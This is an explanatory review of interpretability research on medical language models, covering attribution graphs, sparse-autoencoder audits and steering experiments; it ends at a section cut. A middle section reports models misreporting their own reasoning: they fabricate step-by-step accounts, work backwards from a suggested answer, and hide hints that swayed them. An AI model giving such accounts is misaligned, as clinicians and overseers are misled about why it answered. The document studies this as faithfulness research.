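The graph also gives indirect effects. Pregnancy supplies half of the input to preeclampsia, which supplies 80% of the input to "visual", so pregnancy accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of that answer. The error nodes account for 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 20%. In a large graph, the researchers put these shares into a matrix $N$, ignoring whether each effect is positive or negative, and add up the paths of every length:

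$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

A real graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. The researchers use the totals in $B$ to prune it, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the answer. Pruning usually removes about nine in ten nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by only about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may remain.

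People then name the features and group those that play a similar role. The preeclampsia group includes features that respond to the word itself, to the symptoms, or to any discussion of the condition. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled all the cases they needed.

The graph describes the stand-in, so any claim about Haiku itself is still a hypothesis. As a last step, the researchers test it by intervening on the features in the original model. They name and group the features before they see the results, so they cannot adjust the names and groups to fit.

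### The route to preeclampsia

In the real graph, features for the pregnancy, pain, headache, blood pressure and liver results all fed into the preeclampsia group. Pregnancy contributed by far the most, followed by blood pressure, and the rest contributed weakly. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further signs of the disease, including visual problems and protein in the urine. The model also activated features for diseases of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can cause pain in the same place.

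When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for other preeclampsia symptoms switched off too. The model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. In the made-up graph, setting preeclampsia to zero likewise lowers "visual" from 3.0 to 0.6, which leaves "appetite" highest at 1.4.

This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped determine the answer. If the intervention had just damaged the model, it probably wouldn't have asked a sensible question about the second most likely diagnosis. The result is weaker evidence about how much the features normally contribute, because suppressing features in these experiments can do more than remove them. In another example from the same paper, the researchers set features to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Doing that in the made-up graph, with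 preeclampsia at −4, would push "visual" down to −1.8, a much bigger change than removing the feature would cause.

The paper's three other medical cases become progressively less tidy. A description of a student with fever, confusion and a stiff neck activated meningitis features, which led the model to ask about a rash. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, features for bleeding around the brain led it to ask about neck stiffness, but meningitis features were also active even though meningitis was unlikely.

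The last patient was a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model asked about chest pain. His symptoms fed into features for heart failure. But features for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, also promoted the question, and the symptoms in the prompt fed into those only weakly. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell them apart, so a doctor who saw only the model's question would have no reason to suspect that part of how the model arrived at it was unclear.

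All four are textbook cases, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that they don't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. The researchers find that the model often follows logical steps but also uses many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If clinical prompts were no harder than theirs, a hospital that wanted graphs for 200 recommendations would get about 50 useful ones. Even the useful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

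One reason is that nobody can interpret the error nodes. Haiku's transcoder has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the errors are worse on unusual text. In one request for malware, written in garbled capital letters, nearly every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Clinical notes full of abbreviations and typos might cause similar trouble.

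Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it also does not explain how the model computes them. For example, if a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended and option B is 1945, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked B as correct. It does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that happens when the model computes its attention patterns. This limitation matters for medicine because many tests of medical knowledge are multiple choice.

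The graphs also show only active features, but what is absent can matter as much to a diagnosis as what is present. If the pregnant patient's blood pressure had been normal, the preeclampsia features might have stayed inactive, and the graph for the resulting answer wouldn't include them. A researcher can add inactive features to a graph, but must first suspect that they matter.

The names people give to features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check their names for features involved in adding two-digit numbers, because they could run every possible sum. They had thought one feature was for any sum that ends in 5, such as 17 + 8, but it was only for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Such mistakes are probably more common with features for "abdominal pain" or "possible preeclampsia", where nobody can run every case.

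Finally, the stand-in may work differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another with the effect of removing the first feature. The rank correlation was fairly good, at 0.72. But when they changed features in both the stand-in and the real model, the two diverged more with each layer. In the case studies, they usually tried interventions at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes agreement with the graph look better than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

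### Tracing methods since early 2025

Some of these gaps have narrowed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs of models with public weights, so outside researchers can use the method without access to a Claude model. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to explain attention patterns through features and add them to the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to group features automatically, which reduces the work of naming them by hand.

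Researchers have struggled to eliminate the error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a November paper on a better transcoder, reports a replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts for the best of the four designs it compares. This score is the share of influence on the answer that researchers can trace back to the prompt through features, and it would be 0.8 in the made-up graph above. More than a third of the influence therefore still ran through error nodes, which nobody can read.

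Two papers from 2026 avoid the problem by not using a transcoder at all. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the circuit behind one answer among the model's own components, which are its attention heads and MLP layers. They switch off all but a small set of connections and measure how closely the remaining circuit matches the full model:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

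$L$ is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. "Corrupted" refers to the full model answering a version of the question without its key clue. If $L$ is 0.80 for the full model, 0.30 for the corrupted version and 0.60 for the circuit, the score is $1 - 0.2/0.5 = 0.6$.

Wu and Barez reached an average of 0.6 on general-knowledge exam questions using 5,000 of the 386,713 connections (1.3%) in a small Llama model. An existing method needed about half of all connections to do as well. They reworded each question nine times, found a circuit for each version, and kept whichever best reproduced the model's behaviour on the original.

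The researchers recognised that picking the best of ten circuits could mean picking one that did well by chance. For one question, they found that 66 of the 500 connections in each circuit appeared in all of them, which suggests a small shared core. A doctor couldn't do much with such a circuit, because a connection between an attention head and an MLP layer has no medical name. The researchers suggest adding SAE features afterwards to describe what passes along the connections.

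Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to studying individual neurons, which many researchers had abandoned as too muddled, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used a better method to score each neuron's effect and found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. Because neurons are part of the model, this approach has no error nodes.

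Arora and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who had found that Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas by activating features for Texas and then for Austin. Arora's team found the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B, a different company's model. It's encouraging that another team found them with another method. But the circuit had 257 neurons, from which Arora's team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

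### Clinical concepts in open models

None of this later work traces a diagnosis the way the preeclampsia example does. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) tested on a much larger scale the simpler question of whether models represent broad types of disease internally and use those representations. They ran hospital discharge summaries through 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Professional coders had already assigned each summary a billing code for its main diagnosis, so the researchers didn't have to guess what a feature meant from snippets of text. They grouped the codes into 17 categories, such as circulatory and respiratory diseases.

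Every model had single features that picked out a category fairly well. At the best layer, these features had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. The features responded much less to a bare disease name than to a full note about a patient with the disease.

The researchers then asked the models to name the category of a note's main diagnosis, and strengthened the internal direction for the correct category. This raised the probability of the right answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen family but less than 2 points in the Gemma family. In two Gemma models, including one trained for medicine, the correct direction did no better than random directions of the same size. The evidence that models use these representations is therefore good for Qwen but inconsistent for Gemma.

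Two raters, a senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student, also compared pairs of answers without knowing how the model had produced them. They preferred the answer with the stronger internal concept in 56% of pairs, which could easily be chance. Among the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in concept strength, they preferred it in 76%.

These categories are much broader than a diagnosis. One of the 17 would group preeclampsia with every other complication of pregnancy, and a doctor with a pregnant patient doesn't need software to identify that category. The study's main contribution is a way to check names against expert labels on thousands of real notes. The four cases from Haiku have no such check.

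### Comparing the graph with the written rationale

After answering, Haiku wrote that the patient's presentation strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances would be a red flag for a severe form. This rationale agrees with the graph, so a doctor could have learned the diagnosis behind the question from the rationale alone.

The rationale leaves out that pregnancy and blood pressure counted most and that gallbladder disease was the second-ranked diagnosis. The model also wrote the rationale after the answer, so the rationale can't have caused the answer. At best it accurately reports how the model reached its answer, and in this case the graph is the reason to believe it.

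In other cases, the model's explanation doesn't match its computation. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and combining these results gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the one. That explanation is correct arithmetic but a false account of the computation, much like the guideline criteria on the home dialysis screen.

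Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to multiply a cosine it couldn't calculate by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the final answer to be 4. The graph shows the model working backwards from 4 to choose 0.8 as the cosine, but its written steps present 0.8 as calculated. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written calculation changed to match. Changing the suggested answer is a test that can be run on any model without access to its internals.

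*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for written reasoning to be faithful. The answer must depend on the written steps, and the steps must include every important cause of the answer. The reasoning should also be sound, but this requirement is less strict, because an accurate account of a model's bad reasoning is still faithful.

A model's written reasoning is often incomplete. Barez and colleagues cite tests in which researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Yet 14 of the 35 recent medical AI papers in their sample relied on a model's written reasoning to explain how it reached its answer.

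It also matters which text the doctor sees. Many newer models write a long "thinking" text before a shorter final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced an open model's answer:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

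A doctor who read only the final answer would see the hint mentioned in about a third of cases, while an auditor with the thinking text would see it in almost nine out of ten. Reading the thinking text is therefore an easy way for developers to find many hidden influences before they try circuit analysis. But the study counted references to the hint by keyword, and text can mention a hint without indicating that the model followed it.

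A hint in a medical record could be a referring doctor's remark that the patient probably has gallstones. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests models on clinical questions with cues of this kind, including a colleague's opinion and a patient's belief. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives some reason to worry about such cues, because models in every family it tested were less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. A colleague's opinion can be good evidence, but it is a problem if the model follows that opinion and then presents the answer as its own reading of the lab results.

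*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a direct test on medical questions, in which Afolabi and colleagues deleted written reasoning steps one at a time to see whether the model's answer changed. Only about 10% of steps changed the answer when deleted individually, and deleting a step improved the answer about as often as it made it worse. The 10% probably understates how much the reasoning matters as a whole. If a model notes both high blood pressure and protein in the urine, either might be enough for it to diagnose preeclampsia, so deleting just one would change nothing.

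*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint tests, arguing that a rationale that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When researchers sampled 16 rationales for each question from one small model, at least one rationale mentioned a professor's suggested answer in nearly 90% of cases. The figure stayed below 50% for two other models, and sampling more rationales barely increased mentions of hints hidden in the formatting or metadata. The distinction is fair, but a doctor normally gets one rationale, and if it omits the gallstones remark, it makes little difference to them whether it is called incomplete or unfaithful.

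Circuit tracing might eventually check rationales automatically. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes building an attribution graph for each written step, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses such graphs to find reasoning that doesn't match the model's computation. Both methods rely on transcoders, so their graphs also contain error nodes.

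### Whether the route is medically sound

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. The doctor can't tell from a benchmark score of 95% whether to trust this particular answer. The doctor also can't easily look up how the model did on similar patients, because which patients are similar depends on the unknown diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that trust should depend on whether sound circuitry inside the model produces the answer, and whether the model uses that circuitry reliably and in the right situations.

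The suppression experiment is decent evidence that the preeclampsia features controlled the answer, but we don't know whether the model uses them reliably, because the graph covers only one prompt. To find out, the researchers would have to test patients earlier in pregnancy, patients with lower blood pressure, and the same patient described in the messy wording of a real chart. The need for such tests is partly why others have proposed standards for repeating these findings. Queloz and Beckmann add that several mechanisms in a language model can often do the same job, so the model may use a sound mechanism for this patient and a poor one for the next.

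The graph can't establish that the route is sound. A doctor can see that it is reasonable by knowing that preeclampsia is a disorder of pregnancy and that high blood pressure is part of its definition. A network that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk could have an equally clear graph and pass the same kind of suppression test.

The graph shows that the model moved from a suspected disease to other signs of that disease, but not whether visual disturbances are the best thing to ask about. A good clinician would also consider whether the answer could change the patient's care, and a blood pressure of 162/98 at 30 weeks of pregnancy needs urgent attention whatever she says about her eyesight.

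A doctor might see the investigation summarized in one line, which states that the suggestion depended mainly on the patient's pregnancy and blood pressure. That would fit FDA's interest in key variables under Criterion 4, although, as with the mammogram tool, changing the inputs and observing how the output changes might produce much the same line. The doctor would still need the diagnostic criteria and a urine test to decide whether the patient has preeclampsia.

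## Sparse features used to audit medical models

The researchers who traced the preeclampsia answer had access to the model's internals, which users of closed models lack. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) uses sparse features to check two models' predictions of clinical trial outcomes, treating both models as closed.

Before a trial enrols its first patient, the sponsor registers a protocol, a long document describing the planned study. Knowing at that point whether the trial will finish or stop early would help, but language models predict this poorly. On 250 protocols, deepseek-v4-flash had a balanced accuracy of 61.0% and GPT-5.6-terra had 62.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on trials that finished and on trials that stopped, so guessing would give 50%.

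The sparse features come from a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights are public. Shen ran protocols through Llama and used an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) to turn the activations of one layer into 65,536 features. A language model named 11,082 of them after reading passages that did and didn't activate each one. In a second call, the same model saw only a feature's name and twelve passages, and had to pick the six that activated the feature. Shen kept the 1,772 features whose names passed this test and calls them concepts.

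For each question, Shen then fitted a probe to past trials with known outcomes. The one for early stopping uses 162 concepts, and each concept found in a protocol multiplies the odds of stopping by a fixed factor. For a study of rectal cancer, the calculation was

$$1.25^2 \times 0.78 \times 0.70 \times 0.65 \approx 0.55, \qquad 0.55 \times 1.92 \approx 1.06$$

Odds of 1.06 to 1 are a probability of about 52%, so the probe narrowly predicted that the study would stop. The factors in the first step belong to five named concepts, such as "specific tumor stage or grade criteria". The factor of 1.92 combines 30 weaker concepts that the explanation doesn't list. Without it, the odds would be 0.55 to 1, or a 36% chance of stopping, so the prediction depended on the unlisted concepts.

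The closed model receives only a short text, not this calculation. The text lists concepts in the protocol and how past trials with each one ended. The text for the rectal cancer study included the finding that trials requiring laboratory confirmation of cancer were clearly more likely to have stopped early. Given this text, deepseek-v4-flash changed its answer from "complete" to "terminate", which was correct. Its accuracy on the 250 protocols rose to 71.2%, and it gained between 9.6 and 12.0 points on each of five prediction tasks. Shen tested GPT-5.6-terra only on early stopping, where its accuracy rose to 70.8%.

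These gains are probably somewhat too high. For deepseek-v4-flash, Shen tried several ways of presenting the evidence and reported the best one for each task, choosing it on the same protocols used to compute the scores. One version that Shen ran on all 1,000 test trials gained 6.3 points on early stopping, but it also wrongly flagged 38.7% of the trials that finished, up from 30.8%.

### Why Llama's features can't explain another model's prediction

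Llama and the two closed models have different weights, and Shen never examined the closed models' activations. Llama may represent "confirmation of cancer" while deepseek-v4-flash bases its first answer on something else. Suppressing the feature would change Llama's behavior but not deepseek-v4-flash's, so the features can't causally explain the closed model's prediction.

The written evidence in the prompt has a causal effect on the model's answer. When Shen reversed the direction of every line, the accuracy of deepseek-v4-flash fell to 42.8%, well below its score without help. This result does not show how the model weighed the lines against the protocol.

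The listed factors and the combined one do account for the probe's own prediction, because they are the whole calculation from concepts to odds. Deleting the passages that the probe cited changed its predicted probability 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages. For the passages that the two closed models cited in their rationales, the ratios were 1.4 and 1.2. About one in six of the closed models' quotations wasn't in the protocol. The probe had no such advantage when the task was to estimate the number of participants. A sponsor who wanted a causal account could use the probe alone, but would have to accept 65.2% accuracy instead of 71.2%.

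SAE-Audit's evidence suits a trial planner, who has time to compare each line with past trials. The planner would have to remember that the lines are only associations. For example, requiring a biopsy probably doesn't cause trials to stop, so dropping the requirement wouldn't keep a trial going. A regulator examining the closed model can use the evidence as a second opinion to catch a wrong answer, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

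### A feature for formal wording in MedGemma

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) examined the activations of the model whose behaviour it sought to explain. The study collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, with 92,856 rewordings that a language model had checked for identical meaning. Across nine models, between 3% and 37% of rewordings flipped the answer between yes and no. MedGemma 4B, a small open medical model from Google, answered yes when asked whether an X-ray showed a pneumothorax, but no when asked for "radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung", which means the same thing.

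To find out why, the researchers took 158 of MedGemma's clearest flips. They ran both wordings of each question, converted the activations of layer 17 into 16,384 features, and looked for the features that changed most. Feature 3818 often ranked near the top. They then asked about the same image in many ways. Formal questions activated the feature at a strength of 280 or more, and casual ones usually at less than 50. "Is cardiomegaly present?" scored 312, while "Big heart?" scored 23. A casual question containing the word "evidence" scored only 68, so that word wasn't the trigger. The researchers concluded that formal wording activates the feature, and that the feature makes MedGemma less likely to answer yes.

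They tested this by undoing the change in Feature 3818 for each reworded question and leaving everything else the same. On average, this reversed 45% of the shift in the model's preference for yes over no. It restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. In 43 cases, it reversed less than a quarter of the shift, so other causes must matter too. In one of the paper's examples, MedGemma answered no to a casual question about a collapsed part of the lung and yes to the formal version, which goes against the interpretation.

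The researchers also set the feature to zero for every question in a set of 4,407:

| Change | Questions with a flip | Accuracy | Same answer with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% |
| Unrelated feature set to zero | 15.4% | 78.1% | 66.3% |
| Question rewritten in a standard form | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero and question rewritten | 9.2% | 76.1% | 62.4% |

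A question counts as flipped here if any of its rewordings changed the answer. The comparison of nine models instead counts each rewording separately, and by that measure MedGemma 4B's flip rate on the American X-rays was 6.7%.

Setting the feature to zero stopped the answers to about 210 questions from flipping, but made about 57 correct answers wrong. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many of the new errors were missed findings and how many were false alarms, which the researchers didn't measure separately. Since the feature seems to suppress yes answers, removing it might mostly add false alarms. Rewriting the question prevented about two-thirds as many flips, lost about half as many correct answers, and doesn't require access to the model's internals. Changing features may also be less effective on other tasks, and it failed to correct a model's errors in an experiment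 on triage.

The last column of the table matters because a model can give consistent answers without using the X-ray. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma 27B changed its answer about half as often as the 4B model. But the 27B model gave the same answer to 85% of questions when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image.

"Feature 3818: 312" would mean as little to a radiologist as the raw feature number in the mammogram example. An engineer could use the finding to rewrite questions automatically before the model sees them. A regulator could use it to choose test cases, since it suggests that the consistency tests in FDA's discussion paper should include both formal and casual wording. MedGemma's users would need only the repaired product or a sentence of advice on phrasing questions.

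### Explaining why a search returned a document

Software that answers medical questions often begins by searching a library of documents. The search program turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, added an SAE to this process at the health technology company Doctolib. In their main example, each text has at most 64 active features out of 3,072, and the program ranks passages by

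$$\text{score} = \sum_i q_i\, c_i$$

where $q_i$ and $c_i$ are the strengths of feature $i$ in the question and the passage, scaled so that long and short texts are comparable. Because the program ranks with the features themselves, each product is exactly what that feature contributed.

One question asked how kidney stones affect quality of life. The passage in first place reported that repeated stones make it worse. The passage in sixth place was about a different disease and mentioned stone patients only as a subgroup. Multiplying the published strengths gives these contributions:

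| Feature's label | First passage | Sixth passage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.299 | 0.184 |
| Kidney stones | 0.244 | 0.171 |
| Kidney disease | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.031 | 0.000 |

A second search, about laboratory monitoring for newborns taking retinoids (drugs related to vitamin A), ranked passages poorly. A passage about acne patients came fourth, although its "infant health" feature was at zero. The passage with the monitoring schedule came 23rd. It named the blood tests but never used the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", and the features for those ideas stayed inactive.

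This readability came with weaker search results. The researchers scored searches from 0 to 100, with higher scores for placing relevant documents near the top. On the collection used for training, sparse training raised the score from 53.1 to 57.1, but the same training without sparsity raised it to 61.9. On two other collections of medical literature, the sparse version scored lower than the original search, with 68.8 against 77.2 on one and 31.9 against 38.2 on the other.

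Retrieval is unusual because the passages it returns are themselves clinical grounds. A doctor can read the passage about kidney stones and judge it without knowing why it ranked first. The doctor can't judge a passage that ranked too low to be displayed, but the features can help an engineer examine why it ranked there. The program could show the doctor some of this information too. A note that the fourth passage didn't match "infant" would be easy to understand and check against the text. But if a language model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages, the search features don't show which passages it used.

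### Training a model to ignore note templates

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) used features to change what a model learns. Their models use discharge notes to predict whether intensive care patients will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Such a model can learn shortcuts from a hospital's templates and formatting. The dataset had 49,832 admissions, about 1,830 of which were followed by death within 30 days of discharge.

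The researchers trained SAEs on two existing clinical language models and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite label each feature three times. If it labelled a feature all three times as a formatting or anonymisation mark unrelated to mortality, they subtracted that feature's contribution during training. The marks included line breaks, list separators and the codes that replace patients' names.

The best result with ClinicalBERT was an increase in AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the visible marks from the notes before ordinary training gave 0.855, although deletion worked less well in other settings. The AUROC rose in five of the eight main comparisons with ordinary training and fell in three. Stronger evidence that the labels mattered comes from a test in which the researchers suppressed equal numbers of features of each kind. Suppressing mortality-related features made predictions worse, and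 suppressing formatting features made them better.

For each patient, the program can also list the concepts that raised or lowered the prediction. These concepts are features of the model that makes the prediction, so the list is a partial causal account of it. The program only estimates each feature's effect, and Mu and Chen checked the estimates by removing features on 30 notes. The estimated order closely matched the true order (rank correlation 0.976), but the sizes were less exact.

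Some entries make immediate sense to a doctor, such as palliative care pushing the prediction towards death. But the largest average push towards death in the paper's longer list for ClinicalBERT came from a feature for a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, findings that are usually reassuring. An engineer could test whether the feature actually represents a style of note-writing, but a doctor who saw it at the bedside couldn't tell whether to discount the warning or look for something they had missed.

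### Whether the labels are accurate

Another label in Mu and Chen's list can mislead. Their main table labels feature 6730 "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but a fuller table describes it as any worsening or new symptom. Its sample text mentions fever, worsening pain and drainage, which sounds more like an infected wound. A doctor who read only the short label might search the record for a lung disease the patient doesn't have. Gemini's three runs agreed on whether a feature was an artifact in at least 88% of cases, but a model can make the same mistake three times. Mu and Chen call for clinicians to check the labels.

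Shen tested names more thoroughly, and 16% of the original names passed. Shen later renamed the 162 features in the early-stopping probe, all of which came from the group that passed, and tested the new names on fresh protocols. Of these, 46% passed, and 25% passed a harder test that included passages where the feature was only weakly active. The harder test is closer to how the probe works, since one fairly weak activation can be enough for it to count a concept as present. In the rectal cancer study, the probe linked "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" to a phrase about patients' legal capacity.

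Shen also named random directions in Llama's activations, and 20% of them passed the standard test and 4% passed the harder one. The SAE's features did clearly better than these random directions, but a sensible-sounding name is weak evidence that a feature has a single meaning.

Bouchacourt and Brison asked five medical experts to predict from a feature's label whether the feature would be active on a passage. The experts' averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, but the features came from the 60 with the best automatic scores, out of more than 2,000. A language model's similar predictions for the wider set had a correlation with actual activity of 0.44 on the training collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the others. The label "pandemic impact" in the kidney stone search seems to be one of the weaker ones, because the feature may respond to any effect on people's lives.

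### Whether another SAE would find the same features

SAE training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. They regard an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses.

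The share of features that match across SAEs depends heavily on how many features are active at a time. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three settings on a small language model. With 64 features active, 64% of features had a match in both of the other SAEs. With 128 active, 56% did, and with 256, only 3% did. A match needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart, but at the first two settings the matched features were mostly active on the same words. Mu and Chen's SAEs also keep 64 features active, but on different models, so their share of matching features could be quite different.

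Features that reappear across SAEs also tend to matter more to the model's predictions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Removing features that appeared in nearly every SAE damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many features that almost never reappeared. The unstable features more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Together they covered much the same region of the activations in each SAE, but each SAE divided that region differently.

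Subtracting one direction from MedGemma's activations reduced flips, and that result holds even if no other sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains the direction. The claim that MedGemma has a distinct feature for formal wording is less secure, because another SAE might not contain it. Sadanandan and Behzadan expect that a retrained SAE would contain a feature with the same role, but they don't report testing this. An auditor would need their SAE file as well as the model to repeat the experiment.

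Developers could check the stability of features without training dozens of SAEs. Lim and colleagues predicted which features would reappear from six measurements of a single SAE, with an AUROC of 0.87. A developer could use these predictions to choose which features a clinician should label.

### What the features leave out

SAEs never reconstruct the activations perfectly. The one that Sadanandan and Behzadan used leaves 0.54% of the variation unexplained. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best SAE for medical images leaves about 6% unexplained. Using only ten features, Wesp, Holland and colleagues recovered up to 87.8% of a model's performance on later tasks.

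Even a small unexplained share can matter. A sign of a rare disease might account for almost none of the variation across thousands of X-rays, so an SAE could miss it and still explain more than 99% of that variation. The experiments on MedGemma and the discharge notes subtract only the chosen features and leave the unexplained part in place to avoid damaging the model. But that part could still carry information about a note's template, so suppressing every known formatting feature doesn't prove that the model ignores formatting.

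In Shen's work, a probe that used the full strengths of the sparse features predicted early stopping with 69.3% accuracy on the 1,000 test trials. A probe that used Llama's original activations was 70.4% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. But the feature probe's five largest contributions made up only 2% to 3% of a prediction, too little to explain the prediction. Shen's readable explanations come from the simpler probe, which uses only whether each concept is present and was 64.8% accurate.

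## A triage experiment in which internal knowledge did not correct errors

When a model gives a wrong answer but its activations contain the right one, a developer might hope to use the activations to correct the answer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on medical triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

The experiment tested two open models on 400 short patient cases. Physicians had judged that 144 cases contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction, a dangerous drug combination or a privacy problem, and that the other 256 were benign. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, caught 65 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 benign cases. Steerling-8B, a model designed to be interpretable, caught 51 hazards (35%) and raised 78 false alarms.

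Probes on Qwen's activations did far better. The best had an AUROC of 0.982, so it would rank a random hazard above a random benign case about 98% of the time. Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's activations encode near-perfect information about hazards, but that its output often doesn't reflect it. They tested four ways to close this gap.

### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

Each method changes a model's activations while the model answers. The researchers counted how many hazards the model newly caught and how many it newly missed.

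In Steerling, they changed the strength of 20 labelled concepts. In Qwen, they first used an SAE to raise 20 hazard-related features to their average strength in the cases Qwen had caught. The other two methods push Qwen's activations from the average missed hazard towards the average caught one:

$$d = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{caught}} - \bar{h}_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{caught}} - \bar{h}_{\text{missed}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, d$$

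Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. If the averages were $(4, 3)$ and $(1, -1)$, the difference would be $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. A push of strength 10 would add $(6, 8)$ to the activations.

The paper calls this activation patching at layer 22 and "truthfulness separator vector" steering at layer 23, but the formula is the same and the layers are adjacent, so it is closer to one method tried twice than two separate methods.

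| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard SAE features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: random SAE features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
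| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random push, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random push, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling rows cover only the cases that a physician wrote for the study. The best result, in the last row, would raise Qwen's total from 65 hazards to 80 (56%). The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random push of that strength. At strength 5, though, the layer 23 push gained 10 cases overall while the random one lost 6, so the direction probably matters.

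Even this modest result may overstate the method's success. The researchers computed the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, and they don't report how steering the model along it affected the benign cases. Those cases matter because a model that told every patient to call a doctor would be useless for triage, yet it would correct all 79 misses without missing any other hazard.

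### Steerling's concepts

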